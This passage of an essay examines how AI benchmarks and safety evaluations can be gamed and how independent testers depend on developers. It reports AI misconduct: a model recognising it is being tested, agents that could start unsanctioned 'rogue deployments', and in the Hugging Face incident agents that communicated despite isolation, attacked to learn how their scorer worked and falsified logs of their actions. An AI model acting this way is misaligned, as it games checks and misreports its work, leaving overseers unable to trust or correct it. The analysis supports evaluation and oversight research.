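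The Llama 4 model that did well on the Arena in April 2025 was an experimental one, different from the version that people could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters. TechEDT's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a post that put the downloadable version in 32nd place. Tuning the model for the people who judge it could explain so large a drop, but luck among equally good versions would not.

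Meta had a partial defence. The Arena's rules did not forbid customised versions, and Meta had labelled the model "experimental", as Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges. Meta also denied boosting its scores. But Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist at the time, later said that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He was leaving to start his own company and had no reason to protect Meta, though the admission also reflected poorly on him.

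Llama 4 Maverick is also one of the eight models in Epoch's comparison, and its gap of 2.8 points was the largest, though not statistically significant. Someone who checked only its GPQA score would have found no problem with a launch that misled people about how the model compared with others in conversation.

Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, part of the university's annual survey of AI, likewise reports research suggesting that a high place on the Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the site. Intent to deceive is harder to establish. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) severely criticizes how companies use benchmarks and treats Llama 4 as a clear warning, but it accepts that widespread intentional misconduct is hard, if not impossible, to prove. In medicine, lawsuits produced emails about which gabapentin trials to publish, but no comparable set of documents exists for AI benchmarks.

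### Errors that a rerun repeats

An independent test doesn't correct errors that the tester shares with the developer. AI models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and this text can include the questions and answers of a public benchmark. A model that has seen the answers will score too high no matter who runs the test, just as pooling ten trials does not remove a bias they all have.

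*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the test's coding problems. All three could reproduce parts of the official solutions or the exact wording of some problems. The finding is more believable than an accusation against rivals alone would have been, because OpenAI included its own model and stopped reporting scores on the test.

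The company also had engineers examine 138 problems, out of the test's 500, that o3 often failed. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, about 82 problems, mostly because the automatic marking rejected correct solutions. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%, but *Vibe Coding* (2026) lists a self-reported score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5. Either the model solved most of the faulty problems, perhaps helped by remembered answers, or the faults are less of an obstacle than OpenAI's engineers thought, and running the test again would not show which explanation is right.

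OpenAI recommended switching to a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. *Vibe Coding* gives a top self-reported score of 80.0% on that test and a best result of roughly 59% to 61% in runs by Scale, the company behind it. These two figures are for different models and probably different harnesses, so the gap does not show an exaggeration of 20 points. The newer test is also harder, so the fall from 95.0% to 80.0% does not measure how much the older score was inflated.

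### Safety results

Developers also test whether a model could help someone break into computers or make a weapon, and whether it behaves deceptively. The low share of developer-only results in *Evaluation Cards* suggests that outsiders can rerun many public safety benchmarks. But they usually can't repeat the tests of the most dangerous abilities, because the questions may be too hazardous to publish and the company may have tested a version without the safeguards it adds before release.

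OpenAI states that its mathematics and coding scores are the maximum at any level of effort. But a company testing for dangerous abilities may gain from a low score, which lets it release the model sooner and with fewer restrictions. It can get a low score without falsifying anything. If its testers use a poor harness, allow too little time or give up after a few attempts, the model will look less capable than it would be in the hands of a determined attacker, just as a drug trial that is too small or too short can fail to reveal a side effect.

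A developer's warning about its own model can be much stronger evidence than its reassurance, even when both are based on the same tests. Suppose a developer reports danger with probability 0.60 if its model crosses a danger threshold, and with probability 0.05 if it does not. A warning then has a Bayes factor of 0.60 ÷ 0.05 = 12 in favour of danger, and raises a reader's probability of danger from 0.20 to 0.75. A reassuring report has a Bayes factor of only 0.95 ÷ 0.40, or about 2.4, in favour of safety, and lowers that probability from 0.20 to about 0.10.

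OpenAI gave such a warning in September 2026, when it rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own rules for dangerous capabilities. Astra was its first model to reach that level. The rating had a downside for OpenAI, which limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The warning therefore deserves more weight than an assurance from OpenAI that the model was harmless.

However, a warning can also serve the developer's interest. OpenAI advertised Astra as the leading model for cybersecurity, and warning that a model is dangerously powerful is also a way to advertise its power. If companies raised false alarms 20% of the time, for publicity or out of caution, the factor in the example would fall from 12 to 3. Astra's "Critical" rating is credible mainly because OpenAI gave up sales by restricting the model.

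Meta's disclosure about its model Muse Spark is a more mixed case. According to the blog post *AI Benchmarks Are Starting to Look Like Emissions Tests*, Meta's safety report of April 2026 stated that the model's output mentioned probably being in a test in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks, but in only 2.0% of samples from Meta's own tests. Meta also included an outside evaluator's finding that Muse Spark showed such awareness at the highest rate of any model the evaluator had observed. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere, so these disclosures gave readers a reason to doubt the results. But the lower figure also makes Meta's private tests look more trustworthy than the public ones, and outsiders can't easily check the private tests.

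### Reports on social impacts

Companies can also leave a subject out. In the study of social impacts, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 248 later sources, of which 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 came entirely from developers, and 20 contained results from both. They looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who label data and screen content.

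Researchers who compared AI developers' reporting with third-party evaluations found that the developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and that their reporting on environmental impact and bias had declined. Third parties covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. This contrast was probably widened by the choice of sources, because the researchers kept only peer-reviewed work when they searched for third-party studies but included developers' blog posts and press releases. They also disclose that some of them had worked on models or evaluations in the sample.

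If an AI developer reports nothing on these subjects, that is weaker evidence of a bad result than an unpublished drug trial is, because a reader doesn't know whether the developer measured bias in its latest model and disliked the result, or never measured it. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues interviewed developers, who described something closer to neglect than concealment. They said their companies gave such disclosures low priority unless they helped to sell the product or a rule required them.

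Outsiders can fill some of these gaps without the company's help, for instance by comparing a model's answers about men and women. But only the developer has records of how much electricity the model's training used, where the data came from and what the people who labelled it earned.

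## Who should test AI systems, and on what terms

A test run by an outsider is not necessarily independent. The auditors in Gujarat were outsiders, but the factories chose and paid them, and many of their reports were false. An evaluator of AI systems may take no money from a developer and still need things that only the developer can provide.

### What an outside evaluator depends on

Payment is the most obvious way an evaluator can depend on a developer, but access matters as much. Anyone can question a released model, but evaluators need the developer's permission to test an unreleased one or read the private reasoning it writes before answering. They also need the right to publish their findings and enough time before release to look for dangerous abilities. They usually hope the developer will invite them back.

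Limited access weakened an early outside test of OpenAI's GPT-4. The test was run by the group that became METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of advanced AI. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, the group still needed to test the final version of the model and train it further itself before it could reliably judge the risks. At that stage it had only informal arrangements with companies.

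A clean report can be weaker evidence of safety when the evaluator hopes for future access to the developer's models. Suppose an evaluator clears a safe model with probability 0.95 and a dangerous one with probability 0.10. Its clean report has a Bayes factor of 9.5 in favour of safety. If fear of losing access leads it to soften or drop some findings, so that it clears dangerous models with probability 0.40, the factor falls to about 2.4. That is no better than the developer's own reassurance in the earlier example, so outside testing would have moved the conflict of interest from the developer to the evaluator without reducing it.

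### FrontierMath and the ownership of a test

A developer that pays for a test may control the questions. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the benchmark's mathematics problems. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

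Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024, but OpenAI agreed only ahead of the December announcement of o3's score. Epoch then disclosed the funding, but did not explain until January who owned the problems or who could see them. By then a contractor had complained online that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reports that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. However, Epoch later acknowledged that the contract had allowed it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying.

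Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. In its first apology, in the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch mentioned a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not do so. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately but said Epoch could not vouch for the score before testing the model on the held-out problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

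A test on 50 held-out problems can expose a large exaggeration but will usually miss a small one. If a company claims that its model scores 25%, a result of 6 or fewer correct would be clearly inconsistent with that claim. A model that could really solve 10% of the problems would score that low about three times in four, but one that could solve 20% would do so only about one time in ten.

The economist Paul Romer raised another objection in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, pointing out that OpenAI would still own and see the held-out questions, even without the answers. A company with the questions could hire mathematicians to solve them, or train its model on similar problems. Withholding the solutions gives some protection, because the company would have to cheat deliberately, but the test would be better evidence if the developer had seen nothing in advance.

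Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to the data before they took part, and to publish such arrangements from the start. Disclosure would let readers discount a score, but a sponsor could still own the test, and OpenAI had already commissioned a set of harder problems.

Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, propose running AI tests more like school examinations. Questions would stay secret until the test, every model would run in the same sealed environment, and the organisers would regularly replace old questions. Before the test, the question writers would publish a digital fingerprint of each question and answer. Anyone could later check a released question against its fingerprint, so the writers could not secretly change the question to favour a particular model.

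This would make both leaks and selective reporting harder. The main practical difficulty is the sealed environment. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it receives every question the examiner asks, but if the examiner runs the model, the developer has to hand over its most valuable product.

### METR's rules and their limits

METR is funded mainly by donations. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and its rules bar donations from employees of the leading developers or donations made at their direction. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. It does accept extensive free access to the companies' models, which it needs for its research.

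Testing organizations that refuse money from AI companies still compete with them for staff. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes explains that developers' safety arguments are becoming harder to assess, so METR, which she leads, has to hire people who might otherwise work for the developers. Staff whose next job may be at one of these companies have a reason not to offend them.

METR's donors may also have preferences. Many of them fund it to look for catastrophic risks, and a long run of reassuring findings might make that work seem less urgent. Such a preference would push METR's reports toward finding risk, the opposite of a developer's interest. A reader adjusting for conflicts of interest should consider both.

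The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that also helps to fund METR, doesn't depend on companies or donors for its budget. But no British law requires developers to show it their unreleased models, so it too needs their cooperation.

METR has been unusually open about how this need affects its work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored these models. The companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR describes as an improvement on earlier agreements. However, they could remove or anonymise their own non-public information, and METR pointed out a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions.

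Any company could also withdraw without public notice. Suppose ten companies join such an exercise, four of them have serious problems, and two of those four leave. The published report then covers eight companies, of which 25% have serious problems, although the figure for all ten was 40%. Readers would not know that companies had left, just as they cannot tell when results from unregistered drug trials are missing.

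METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies affected the report. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. One reader commented under the summary that the evaluator depends on the relationship more than the company depends on the evaluation.

That is a fair description of METR's bargaining position, but the report still included a finding unfavorable to the companies. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. Because METR had reasons to go easy on the companies, the finding that agents could have started these deployments is fairly strong evidence, while the more reassuring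 finding about shutting them down deserves a little more caution.

### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe their terms as well as their findings:

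| Term | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Payment | None, but about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models |
| Time at OpenAI | Six days over three visits |
| Data | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files |
| Scope | Dates set by OpenAI; its own investigation and planned fixes excluded |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |

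The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a shared software store, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the test's automatic scorer worked. Faults in the test had made many of the agents' tasks impossible to complete properly. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small successful falsifications.

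These findings are embarrassing for OpenAI, but the company helped produce them. The investigators' first visit was planned for two days. After they asked how OpenAI had assembled the data, the company invited them back. When they noted gaps in their second private report, it invited them again and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. A company intent on hiding the episode would probably have stopped after the first visit.

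The limits on publication seem to have done less damage than the limits on scope. The investigators' private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so they paraphrased some of the others. They state that, apart from removals the report mentions, OpenAI took out nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers can't verify this, but most company-funded drug trials are published without a comparable statement.

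The scope mattered more because it excluded OpenAI's conduct after the attack. Outsiders could report what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI had investigated competently or whether its fixes would work. OpenAI published its own account, which drew partly on the outside investigation. Wijk and colleagues did not see that account before publication or check its claims, so their report should not count as an endorsement of it.

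They were also aware that a harsh report might discourage other companies from giving outsiders access, and they say this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, even though OpenAI had paid no fee. They stand by their conclusions.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access and editorial independence like those of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. METR itself wants independent researchers to conduct, or at least review, investigations of the most serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

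An investigation on OpenAI's terms was still much better than none. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that Microsoft never published a report on why this happened. Other developers therefore had little chance to learn from the incident.

### Industry ties among AI researchers

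Many AI researchers at universities have ties to companies, so evaluators drawn from universities are not necessarily independent. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots, and found that 27.65% had at least one author with a company affiliation. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, rose to a peak of 36% in 2022, and was still more than a third in 2024. At EMNLP, one of the field's leading conferences, it was 35% over the whole period, compared with 18% at workshops.

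These figures show only how common the ties are. Bosten and Kleinberg did not compare the results of papers with and without industry authors, so they did not test for a funding effect. Their measure counts a company employee's paper on grammar as having a conflict of interest, but misses a professor who receives a company grant and lists only her university. They suggest that the field's conferences should require authors to declare their interests, as most scientific journals do. Researchers would need such declarations to find out whether the ties affect results.

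In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) searched the web pages and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for grants and earlier jobs. Of the 149 whose funding they could determine, 77 (52%) had at some time received money directly from a large technology company. They could not determine the funding of the other 118, so the share among all 267 could be anywhere from 29% to 73%.

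Among professors who had published on AI ethics, 19 of the 33 with known funding (58%) had received such money. For the remaining professors, the figure works out to 58 of 116 (50%). The difference is small and could easily be due to chance. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted graduate funding and past employment, including internships, 32 of the 33 had some tie. A summer internship twenty years ago is weak grounds for discounting a professor's work, and Abdalla and Abdalla say they do not mean to question anyone's integrity.

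They compare technology companies with the tobacco industry, which paid for a lot of good science to look responsible. The industry's research council boasted in 1986 that it had spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, and some went to research that might shift the blame for lung cancer to other causes, such as keeping pet birds. As with the heart-rhythm drugs, the funder could influence the field by choosing whom to support.

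The tobacco comparison suggests what to look for, but it is weak evidence about what technology companies are doing. Documents from lawsuits revealed what tobacco executives intended. Abdalla and Abdalla had no comparable documents and do not claim to have shown intent. They also acknowledge that technology companies have probably done more good than harm, and that the four universities are not typical. They chose tobacco partly to provoke a "negative gut reaction" in colleagues who saw no problem with company money. Rosenbaum objected to this kind of appeal to disgust in medicine, and the objection seems right here.

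Ties to companies can also affect advice to governments. Casper and colleagues examined an article by seventeen researchers that called for strong evidence before governments adopt far-reaching AI rules. The article did not disclose that five of the researchers held company positions. They included a vice-president at Meta and several company founders. The publisher later added a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them. Readers can check the article's reasoning, but policymakers also rely on such authors' judgement about how much evidence is enough, so they need to know who employs them.

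### The case for testing by developers

Developers have good reasons to do much of the testing themselves. They know how they trained a model and which software brings out its best performance, and they can test early versions while there is still time to fix a fault. Outsiders make mistakes that an insider would avoid. In the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues at first mistook an agent's name in the agents' messages for a stage of a project, and learned what it was only on their third visit. They also had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and those agents were often unreliable.

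This is a strong argument for having developers' staff help outside evaluators, but a weaker one for letting the company decide what those evaluators may examine or publish. Merck's scientists also knew more about Vioxx than anyone else, which made their cooperation valuable but also made it harmful for them to stay silent.

Security is a more serious objection. An evaluator with access to an unreleased model could leak trade secrets or help someone steal the model, and each organisation with access is another target for hackers. Full details of a dangerous ability could also help people misuse it.

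Evaluators can reduce these risks without giving up their independence. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Evaluators can also work on the developer's premises, as they did at OpenAI, so that the most sensitive data never leaves the building. Some risk remains, but a company's own employees can leak secrets too.

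METR's strictest level of secrecy also covers which developer it is working with, so outsiders may not know that an evaluation took place if it never becomes public. A public register could solve this by recording that an evaluation had begun and revealing the entry after a fixed delay, without technical details.

### Who chooses and pays under the new arrangements

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Later that month, leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for external auditors. Embedded evaluators could see problems that outside testers would miss, and would make it harder for a company to hide a failed test. But if the company picks them, pays them and can end the arrangement, it has the same power over them as the Gujarat factories had over their auditors.

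As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI developers, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. State approval might have kept out the worst certifiers, but if developers could choose among several, the certifiers would have had a reason to compete by being lenient. Another California bill, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also receive reports of misconduct. That would add some oversight, but companies could still choose their own auditors.

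The European Commission has a stronger power under the EU's AI Act. It can evaluate a general-purpose AI model when the developer's information is not enough to judge whether the developer complies with the law, or when it needs to investigate a serious risk. It can appoint independent experts to do the work, require access to the model, and fine a developer that refuses. Because the regulator chooses the evaluator and the developer cannot simply withdraw, this arrangement is much closer to the reformed system in Gujarat. Its main weakness is that the Commission may use the power rarely, or only after a model is on sale. The Commission also needs people who can do the work, and the European AI Office already pays METR for technical help.

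In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that governments and charities pay for continuous testing by organisations other than the developers. A levy on developers, like the one Angell proposed for drug companies, could fund this testing instead, provided that no developer chose the evaluator its payment funded.

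Random assignment, which was part of the Gujarat reform, would be harder to copy because it needs a pool of competent evaluators, and few organisations can currently test the most advanced models. A regulator could start with the random re-checks, by having a second evaluator repeat a sample of the first one's tests within days of a model's release. The developer would have to keep the exact version that the first evaluator tested and give the second evaluator access to it.
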